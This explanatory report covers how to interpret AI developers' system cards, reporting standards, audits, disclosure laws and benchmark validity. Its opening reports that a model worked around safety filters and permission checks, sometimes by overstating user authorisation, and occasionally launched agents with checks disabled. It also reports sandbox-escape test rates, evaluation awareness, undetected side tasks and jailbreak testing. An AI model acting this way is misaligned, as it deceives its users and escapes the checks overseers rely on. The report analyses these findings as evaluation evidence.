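The alignment part contains some evidence from real work. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic puts these cases at fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. Because nobody staged these situations, they are better evidence about normal use than a simulation would be. But the count leaves out anything the monitoring missed, and Anthropic's staff may use the model differently from its customers.

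Simulated tests can produce enough cases for a comparison. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic put models in a closed computing environment, or sandbox, that had been deliberately weakened, and gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The fall from 21% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios in 1,800, which is too small to show that either is better. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

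### What the card leaves to other documents

A system card does not always contain the whole argument for its conclusions, so readers may need other documents to judge them. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Opus 5.5 as low and refers readers to its August *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasoning. That report breaks the argument into eight claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report came out before Opus 5.5, so the rating depends on those claims still holding for the newer model. The September card for Mythos 5.1 includes the kind of evidence that could undermine them. Anthropic found that model to be among the most capable it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected, and treated this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

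Launch announcements leave out more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) has a short safety summary near the top, which highlights the model's record scores on an automated audit of its behaviour and its better resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads). The card's summary reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious agentic requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared, but the announcement's safety summary does not mention this.

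OpenAI's announcement contains the benchmarks of professional, scientific and everyday work that OpenAI uses to promote the GPT-6.2 models, but none of the four main parts of OpenAI's system card is about general performance. Anthropic includes such benchmarks in its system card.

Google divides its material further, as its documents for Gemini 3 Pro show.

| Developer and model | In the card | In other documents | Missing from the card |
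|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (2026) | Threshold decisions, safeguards, behaviour, alignment | Preparedness Framework, launch announcement | A part on general performance |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | Threshold decisions, safety tests, alignment, capabilities | Responsible Scaling Policy, Risk Report | The full argument about alignment risk |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | A short description and the conclusion that the model reached no critical capability level | Report on severe risks, supplement on methods | Definitions of those levels |

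Meta's April 2026 report on Muse Spark contains both its pre-safeguard and post-safeguard judgements of chemical and biological risk. xAI's August 2025 model card for Grok 4 groups safety tests under abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities, which roughly match safeguard, propensity and capability evaluations. xAI sets out its risk policy in a separate framework.

### One result in detail

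OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader needs to know how OpenAI built and ran the test to interpret those numbers.

The prompts were a fixed set of attacks, which OpenAI produced by instructing attacker models, including its own GPT-Red, to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Other sets covered biological risks and violence. The test used the main model without the safeguards OpenAI uses in the product, such as classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content), so an attack that succeeded in the test might fail against the product.

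The metric is the share of attacks in which the model refused to give unsafe help. OpenAI does not say in its description of this test who or what judged the replies. This matters in borderline cases, because a reply that opens with a refusal and then gives half the answer could be counted as either a refusal or unsafe help.

The share of successful attacks fell from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. But the attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage. If two models are equally easy to jailbreak but have different weak spots, testing both with prompts that were chosen because they work on the first will make the second look safer. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected the older models to do badly for this reason, and says their scores do not represent real use. The result is good evidence that Astra resists the kinds of attacks that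 worked on its predecessors, but it probably overstates how much harder Astra is to jailbreak in general.

Astra might also have learned to recognise particular attackers during training, so OpenAI took half the prompts in each set from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. A combined score can still hide a gap between the two halves. If Astra had refused every prompt from the familiar attackers, an overall refusal rate of 91.5% would mean that it refused only 83% of those from the new one.

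OpenAI also gives 95% confidence intervals, which show how much the score might vary by chance with a different sample of similar prompts. The intervals do not account for new kinds of attack.

A second test in the same section addresses some of these weaknesses. Attackers converse with the model and adapt their approach to its answers, so the comparison depends less on prompts that happened to defeat an older model. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one of a set number of attempts. This standard is demanding, since a model that resisted each attack with 99% probability would have only about a 37% chance of resisting all of 100 independent attacks (0.99¹⁰⁰). Astra improved on earlier models in this test too, against attackers quite unlike those in its training. This is stronger evidence of a general improvement than the rise from 59% to 91.5%.

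Anthropic's agentic tests of Opus 5.5 raise the same issues about test conditions. Anthropic ran them in Claude Code, its programming tool, and in tasks where the model operates a computer, without the additional safeguards it uses in production. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security work and refused malicious requests least often. The model may be more willing to do what people ask without being any better at telling good requests from bad, which would explain both findings. The card's summary ranks the models without giving the rates, so Opus 5.5 could have come last on refusals by one percentage point or by 20. The ranking is a reason to look closely at the production safeguards, but it doesn't measure how often the finished product would help an attacker.

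### How reports change after release

OpenAI and Anthropic revise their cards after publication and list the changes at the front. The change log for GPT-6 Astra has six entries for September 2026, the month of its release.

One entry records that OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, the test of medical conversations, on 22 September because it had misconfigured the original evaluations. Any HealthBench score copied from the card in the previous 19 days may therefore be wrong. The entry gives neither the old scores nor the new ones, so a reader without an earlier copy of the card can't tell how large the error was.

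Anthropic has sometimes been more specific. In its card for Opus 4.6, it lowered one score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, from 86.81% to 86.57%. An improved check had found 11 cases in which the model reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still got eight right. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the three it lost account for the whole change. The card's log also records an earlier change that affects which test a score refers to. Anthropic replaced every mention of "OSWorld" with "OSWorld-Verified", a revised version of that test.

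Other entries in the Astra log affect how to interpret the results without changing them. On 9 September, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, since good behaviour on those is better evidence that the training carries over to new situations. On the same day, it rewrote a section about "metagaming", its term for a model reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, rather than only about the task. The revised section makes clearer that OpenAI measures only the metagaming that appears in the model's written reasoning. It also separates metagaming from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the test result, because a model that wonders whether it is being tested has not necessarily done anything wrong. OpenAI removed a comparison chart from the section to reduce confusion, so an article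 that relied on the chart would no longer match the card.

OpenAI also updated some of the alignment tests. It kept the original results in the main text and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Readers need the appendix to compare Astra with a model tested on the new versions.

The scores of older models can also change. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol in the Astra card may therefore differ from the score in Sol's own card, even if both are correct. Comparing scores within a single card is usually safer than subtracting a score in an old card from one in a new card, which can give a misleading measure of progress.

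Developers sometimes revise a safety report when they release the model more widely. OpenAI listed five "most important things to know" in the card for the limited preview of GPT-5.6 and six in a later edition. Citing "the GPT-5.6 system card" without a date would leave readers unsure which edition to check.

### Variants without a card of their own

Developers often sell several versions of a model, and they don't always write a card for each. Sometimes one card explicitly covers several models. OpenAI used a single card for the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and gave all three the same threshold ratings. The GPT-6.2 card covers two models, Astra and Sol, but only one of them reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, so a statement about "GPT-6.2" may not apply to both.

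Other variants first appear in an appendix to an existing card. OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card 19 days after publishing it. A week later it added another on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI had already tested Astra, but an agent that runs continuously can do things that a model answering one request at a time can't, so the earlier results don't fully describe dots.

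The name "Pro" can refer to a setting instead of a separate model. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, "gpt-5-thinking-pro" is the gpt-5-thinking model with parallel test-time compute, which uses extra computing power to pursue several lines of work at once. For GPT-5.5 Pro, OpenAI relied mostly on the base model's results and ran separate tests only where it thought the extra computing power could materially affect the risks or safeguards.

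GPT-5.4 Pro has no card of its own, so its users have to draw conclusions from tests of a related model. How reliable those conclusions are depends on what was measured. If a base model solves a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, a variant that makes eight independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer would succeed about 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). Real attempts are not fully independent, and a model can't always recognise its best answer, so the actual gain would probably be smaller. Still, a base model's score on a dangerous task is better read as a minimum for the Pro variant than as an estimate of its ability. Refusal rates are harder to apply to the variant, because extra reasoning could help a model recognise a harmful request or find a way to comply with it. Only a test of the variant itself would show which effect is larger.

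## What must a report disclose, and how much can outsiders check?

OpenAI did not say who judged the replies in its jailbreak test of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic ranked Opus 5.5 last at refusing malicious requests but did not give the rates. Omissions like these can leave readers unable to interpret a result. In 2025, three groups of researchers each listed what a report should contain.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of three 2025 proposals for what evaluation reports should disclose. Published in August, it covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, which the researchers revised after comments from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and civil society. A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for meeting the complete version. *Audit Cards*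 (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from April, focuses more on the circumstances of a test, such as who ran it and who paid for it. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), from November, proposes a short standard summary for general-purpose models. It is separate from Evaluation Cards, the 2026 reporting system by Reuel and colleagues.

STREAM and Audit Cards assess only reporting. A developer could get full marks for an honest and complete description of a bad test, but readers could at least see that the test was bad.

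### What a reader needs to know about a test

To interpret a score, readers need to know which scores would be worrying. Under STREAM, a developer should describe the kind of attacker it has in mind, state which results would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous capability, and disclose whether it chose those cut-offs before running the test. A developer that sets a cut-off after seeing the score can choose one that gives the answer it wants. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate such cut-offs with an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores below 60% probably lacks expert-level skill, because the test is easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so more testing is needed.

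An example question shows how hard a test is and what it covers. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) discuss a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic gave the topic but no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, which would be more worrying.

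The answer format can hide a difference between models. For its report on o3, OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI did name the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so it is understandable that the report left out the harder version. A warning that scores on the easier version might be near their ceiling would still have helped.

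When answers are not multiple choice, a person or a model has to grade them. STREAM covers the qualifications of human graders, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed. If a language model grades the answers, the report should name it and compare its grades with those of people. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised answers from their own model family and scored them more generously. They also cite a case in which good answers lost marks because the grading rules were too strict, which on a test of dangerous knowledge would make a model look safer than it is.

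A low score can come from a weak model, a poor test set-up or a model that refused to answer. To tell these causes apart, a reader needs to know the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, the prompts, the tools and the limits on time or length. In another of STREAM's invented examples, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 52.6% with better scaffolding (the software that organises a model's work on a task). It reaches 63.7% when it is also given longer time limits and the best of five attempts is counted. If 60% were the level of concern, the developer's choice of conditions would determine whether the model reached it.

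A model's score is much easier to interpret beside human scores than beside those of earlier models. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One comparison is unfair to the experts, however, because they took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. STREAM covers how many people took part, what they knew, how long they had and how they were paid, because experts who are rushed or have no reason to try will score low and make the model look more dangerous than it is.

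The remaining STREAM criteria concern the developer's conclusion. The developer should state what evidence would have changed its mind, describe any serious disagreements, predict how much the model might improve after release, and disclose how long its safety staff had to consider the results. This review time matters because developers have released some past models only days or hours after testing them.

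EvalCards adds two requirements for any general-purpose model. The report must list the languages and kinds of input that the developer tested, since the model may support many more. It must also give a procedure for disputing a result, with a named team and a timetable for replies. Without such a procedure, an outsider who finds an error has no assurance that anyone will correct the report.

### How published reports compare

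Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their overall comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only in part. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, fully describing how the testers got the model to perform at its best, and stating what would have changed the conclusion.

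The reports were less complete on individual tests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test, on laboratory protocols, but only eight of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was five of 19. The companies often left out different information, so each could have improved its report by including what the others disclosed. For the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

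For most tests, two of the three researchers judged the reports independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment. But all three had helped to write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard of good reporting to documents that predated it. They chose companies that were already among the most open, and some others published too little to compare. Release documents have grown much longer since then, and may do better on some points. At least one gap has persisted. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that, for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had not made clear which score would have changed its conclusion.

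Staufer and colleagues scored a wider range of documents, 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers. They rated each item from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive), and the mean across all items was 0.86.

| Item | What the report should explain | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | What the evidence cannot support | 1.30 |
| Scope | What the testers evaluated and why | 1.25 |
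| Method | How they did it and how to read the scores | 1.15 |
| Justifications | Why they chose these methods and measures | 1.10 |
| Review | Who checked the work and how to report errors | 1.10 |
| Testers | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | How the test is supposed to relate to real outcomes | 0.56 |
| Access | What the testers could use, including time and money | 0.35 |
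| Integrity | Who selected the testers and who paid them | 0.15 |

The two lowest scores concern the information a reader needs to judge whether a tester was independent and had a fair chance of finding problems. A tester given two days and a heavily safeguarded model may find nothing wrong even if the model has problems. Only three of the 20 reports included even minimal information on selection and pay, and all three came from developers. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute included none, although independence is a large part of the value of an outside test. A low score means the reader can't rule out a conflict of interest from the report, but it isn't evidence of one.

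Disclosure also varied within companies. Four Google documents scored between 0.56 and 1.44, so a company's name is a poor guide to how much a document discloses.

In EvalCards, Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in their summary for three models using everything they could find, including technical reports, blogs and code repositories. The safety evidence for OLMo 2, an open model, was a single average of 80.6 across six sets of tests. A model that scored 96 on five of the sets and below 4 on the sixth would have the same average. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the developer's blog mentioned training in 119 languages, but the benchmarks the researchers traced covered only 63, and they found no safety evaluations. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, they found 13 benchmark scores but could not establish the metric or the prompting method behind any of them. Google announced that a safety committee had reviewed the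 model but did not give the committee's findings.

These three models, from 2024 and 2025, can't show how often such details are missing across the industry. But the researchers searched several sources by hand for each model, so it is less likely that the missing details were in another document.

### What the Evaluation Cards audit found

Reuel and colleagues used software to look for similar gaps on a much larger scale. As of June 2026, their database held 101,955 results for 5,816 models, contributed by 30 organisations. (The abstract gives 101,843 results, but the difference is too small to affect the findings.) The results came from testing software, public leaderboards and volunteers. Their software matched different names for the same model or benchmark, then checked which details accompanied each score.

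The researchers' first finding is that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For ordinary tests, they checked only for temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, they also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and found neither in any record.

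This standard is lenient in some respects, because a record could meet it with both settings but without the prompt, which someone would need to repeat the test. It can also be too strict, since users cannot set the temperature on some reasoning models. A blank field shows only that the setting was not in the database. The developer may have published it in a document that nobody had transcribed.

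Developers' own results were the least complete. In 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Part of the difference may come from how results reach the database. Standard testing software can record settings automatically, but a record copied from an announcement contains only what the announcement included.

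The second finding is that 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark in the database had results from only one party, so there was no second measurement to compare. Popular tests are more likely to have one. On MMLU-Pro, for example, 41.4% of the 401 models had results from two or more sources.

Organisations often reported different scores for the same model on the same metric. In 94 of the 181 groups that could be compared directly (51.9%), scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The study also reports such a difference in 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporting party, but presumably most of these roughly 900 pairs did not have two scores on the same metric. The 51.9% is therefore the better estimate of how often comparable scores disagree, though it is based on only 181 groups, which are unlikely to be typical of the whole database.

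Scores can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. The threshold isn't adjusted for chance, and on a test with 30 questions, two extra correct answers are enough to exceed it. Differences in prompts and settings can explain other disagreements. The largest disagreement in the study is over Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same model.

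Errors in matching names could affect both headline figures. The researchers checked 200 model names and 200 benchmark names and found that the software identified 98.3% of the models correctly but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. Treating one benchmark as two hides cases in which several parties reported the same test, and treating two as one creates false disagreements, so both errors make reporting look worse than it is.

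The audit also found that the median benchmark had only three of the 28 documentation items the researchers looked for (10.7%). This low median mostly reflects missing summaries. Many of the items come from automatically written summaries, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a summary had 93% of the items and the rest had 11%. The median is therefore weak evidence of how well the creators of benchmarks without one documented their work.

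The finding about missing settings is the best supported of the three, because Dhar and colleagues found the same problem when they searched by hand. The exact percentages come from one growing database and will change as people add to it.

### What outsiders can check for themselves

Anyone with access to a model and the questions can rerun a public benchmark. SecureBio did this with o1 and o3 and found an improvement that did not appear in OpenAI's own result. Outsiders need the original settings to check the developer's number, but they can produce a useful number of their own without them.

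Outsiders cannot check much of a system card this way. They usually cannot get the private question sets or the model versions without safeguards that developers use for capability tests. They also cannot repeat Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's work. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that, for such reasons, even a very detailed report may not allow replication. A reader then has to judge the result from the description of the method, so a full description matters more for private tests than for public ones.

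Reuel and colleagues found that results reported only by developers were more common for agentic benchmarks (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%). The safety figure covers only the benchmarks in their database, so it does not show that anyone has repeated the private tests of weapons knowledge or sabotage on which developers base their threshold decisions.

Independent comparisons can reveal omissions that someone reading a single report could easily miss. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers, including three Chinese companies, reported about their tests for dangerous capabilities. Its entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 credits Anthropic with running the final rounds of testing on the same version that it released. It also notes that Anthropic gave priority to biological risks and did no evaluations of chemical risk,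 internally or externally. The comparison dates from November 2025, several Claude releases ago, so it may not reflect Anthropic's current practice.

### Why developers withhold details

Publishing some details could help an attacker. A full question about modifying a pathogen, with a model answer, might work as instructions, and a list of successful jailbreaks would show people how to get past the safeguards. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. Companies may also want to keep their testing methods from competitors.

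McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, instead of publishing them, and include a statement from that body in the report. Under STREAM, the developer gets the same credit as if it had published the details. For sample questions, they recommend blacking out the dangerous parts. Their invented example hides the names of the pathogen and the gene but still shows that the question asks for a detailed laboratory procedure and that a good answer includes about 600 words of protocol. Publishing one question from a set of 33 would also keep the other 32 private.

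Confidential review gives readers the reviewer's judgement instead of the evidence, so its value depends on who the reviewer is and what they confirm. "We received the data" is much weaker than "we examined the prompts and agree that the testing was thorough." Readers would also need to know how much time and access the reviewer had and who paid for the work. Reports in the Audit Cards study covered these items worst.

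Time pressure is a more likely reason than secrecy for many of the gaps, since developers write these reports on tight commercial schedules. Disclosing the number of test runs, the graders' qualifications and the time allowed for review would not help anyone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that many of the answers needed only a few sentences.

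### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have each adopted rules on what developers of the most advanced models must disclose. Regulators receive information that the public does not.

| Rules | For the public | For the regulator | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) and AI Act | A summary of the Model Report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full Model Report | Fines under the AI Act for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information |
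| California's SB 53 (2025) | A transparency report with each new frontier model, and a general safety framework | Summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety information broadly similar to California's | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

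The EU code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, these developers give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must explain why the developer considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These requirements resemble two of the STREAM criteria that none of the three reports from spring 2025 met. The AI Office should therefore be able to check things that readers of a public card cannot.

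The public version can be much less detailed, with only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. The developer can remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A signatory could therefore follow the code and still publish a summary that scores poorly on STREAM.

California's law requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish basic facts about each model when they release it, including its intended uses, supported languages and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can put all this in a system card. The law doesn't specifically require them to disclose the number of questions, the prompts, the settings or the margin of error,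 so a report may comply and still leave readers unable to interpret a score.

Developers in California may black out text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. This is better than silent omission because readers know that something is missing. Unlike STREAM's proposal, California's rules do not require an independent body to examine the hidden text before the report comes out.

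California's rule on false statements covers a developer's claims about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. For larger developers, it also covers claims about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that honestly relied on a weak test might have a defence even if its conclusion was wrong. An exaggerated score on an ordinary coding benchmark would probably fall outside the rule, although general consumer protection law might apply.

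In the EU, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. This gives developers a strong reason to answer the regulator accurately, but it protects people who have only the public summary less directly.

New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The two laws still differ on the deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and normally 15 days in California. A faster report helps the state respond to an incident, but it does not give the public more detail about the tests a developer ran before release.

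## How does a test score become a claim about use?

A report could meet every disclosure standard and still describe only how one system did on one set of questions. A law firm that reads about a high score on a legal reasoning benchmark wants to know whether its lawyers will write sound memos with a product built on the model. To conclude from the score that they will, the firm has to make five inferences, each resting on an assumption that could be false.

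| Inference | Assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| From the answers scored to similar questions | The questions are a fair sample, and the model did not see them in training | Results on new questions of the same kind, and repeated runs |
| From similar questions to an ability | The questions require the ability and little else | Agreement with other tests of the ability, and a study of the errors |
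| From the ability to new tasks | The ability carries over to work in a different form | Results for several models on both the test and the new tasks |
| From the tested system to the released one | Differences in version, tools and safeguards do not matter | A test of the released system |
| From the system's output to what users achieve | People catch the errors and make good use of the rest | A study of the finished work |

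The inference to an ability depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality its creators say it measures. The three inferences after it depend on external validity, the degree to which a result holds for users, tasks and settings outside the test.

### From the answers to an ability

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its creators could have asked. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how creators choose that sample and what they claim from it. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search and then to 522 with a language model. From those, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

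Only 17.1% of these benchmarks used random sampling for any of their questions, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain. Such data can be unrepresentative in ways that are hard to notice. For example, students take the AIME mathematics competition without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on them and still fail when the same methods involve larger numbers.

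The most direct check is to test the models again on new questions. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes such a check for 24 entries on a leaderboard of AI agents. Scores on public and unpublished tasks differed by only 2.7 points on average, but only 80% of single tests had the same outcome on all three runs. An average can therefore be a good estimate for similar tasks even though it does not show whether the agent will succeed at a particular one. Bean and colleagues, however, cite research in which scores fell significantly when models attempted new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, probably because the original questions had leaked into training data.

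The inference from similar questions to an ability is harder to check, because people disagree about what the ability is. In the review, 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity. A score can also reflect skills the creators did not mean to test. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a set format, so a model could lose the mark for a correct answer in the wrong format. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but are less comfortable treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

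The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, such as the internal tests in many system cards.

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that calling a benchmark valid or invalid in itself makes little sense, because a score can support one claim but not another. They distinguish a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, an abstract quality such as reasoning. Besides construct and external validity, they consider whether a test covers its subject (content validity), whether its scores agree with or predict some other measured result (criterion validity), and what happens when people act on the scores (consequential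 validity).

They apply this to GPQA, the set of 448 difficult science questions. Suppose a developer claims that its model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA measures almost exactly that, so the main remaining doubt is whether it covers the three subjects well. Experts wrote the questions and do much better on them than other people, which is good evidence that the questions require specialist knowledge, though some topics may be missing. To claim that the model can answer specialist science questions in general, the developer also needs results from other fields and other question formats.

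A claim that the model has general reasoning ability needs much more evidence. GPQA scores should rise and fall with scores on other reasoning tests, and should not simply reflect how much the model has memorised. GPQA results alone cannot show either. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers by four of the same researchers, gives Anthropic's phrase "graduate-level reasoning capabilities" as an example of a claim needing this kind of scrutiny.

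Some of these disputes are about what terms mean. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) recommends borrowing methods from the social sciences, where researchers turn a broad idea into an explicit definition before they design a way to measure it. Lawyers could then debate what "legal reasoning" should include without knowing how the test works, and testers could separately debate whether the questions fit the definition.

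### From the ability to the user's work

A buyer can sometimes use a test score to choose a model without defining the ability behind it. Salaudeen and colleagues note that if scores on mathematics olympiad problems reliably predict scores on textbook algebra, a teacher choosing a model for algebra can use the olympiad scores without deciding what "mathematical reasoning" is. Someone first has to establish that relationship by giving several models both tests.

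A test can also look like a good measure of a quality but fail to predict behaviour. In a 2026 study, Jung and colleagues gave language models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral views in people. The scores were related to each other as psychological theory predicts, and models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores. But the models' rankings on the questionnaires did not agree with their rankings by behaviour on corresponding tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. A developer who used the questionnaires to pick the least sexist model could have picked one whose behaviour was among the most sexist.

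Most benchmark creators do not collect the evidence that would reveal such a problem. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 31.2% of the articles compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

A released product may differ from the tested system, which is easy to miss when both have the same name. The product may add safeguards, fallback models, instructions and data, and only a test of the complete product covers these differences.

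*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes first-order effects, meaning the system's immediate output, from second-order effects, the longer-term results of using it. A benchmark can show how often a summary is accurate, but researchers have to observe people using accurate summaries to find out whether they improve anyone's work. Schwartz and colleagues therefore call for more field testing. Because it is a position paper, *Reality Check* does not measure how far benchmark results and user outcomes differ.

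### Two sound studies that do not join

Even good evidence for each inference may not support a conclusion about use. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) proposes a "projectibility audit" to check whether separate studies fit together. Projectibility is whether a result justifies a particular conclusion about unobserved cases. The auditor describes each study's starting point and end point using five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Where one study's end point differs from the next study's starting point, someone has to supply evidence that the difference does not matter.

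Reynolds's main example is a group of employment lawyers in Ontario considering a product built on a language model. The model's developer reports a high legal reasoning score. The product searches the firm's legal database and drafts a one-page memo, which a lawyer checks line by line. The firm plans its own study, using requests from its files about whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice a dismissed employee should get.

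| Field | Developer's benchmark | Firm's study |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model alone | The model with its database, instructions, citation checker and human review |
| Population | Questions that come with the relevant legal materials | Requests on two subjects, for which the product must find the law itself |
| Conditions | The benchmark's prompt and scoring | The firm's database and written review procedure |
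| Outcome | Correct answers | Serious defects in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the benchmark test | A later set of the firm's files, with the product kept unchanged |

The two studies differ in every field, although both concern "legal tasks".

Reynolds then works through invented results. Before the study, the firm decides to approve a type of request only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of final memos have a serious defect, and if no final memo has a citation that leads nowhere. For termination clauses, 38 of 200 drafts have a serious defect, but only one defective memo remains after review. The 95% upper limit on the defect rate is 2.35%, so the product passes. In a harder version, where the testers add irrelevant cases to the search results, two defective memos remain and the limit is 3.11%, so the result is inconclusive. For notice periods, 18 of 200 final memos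 are defective after review, and the product fails.

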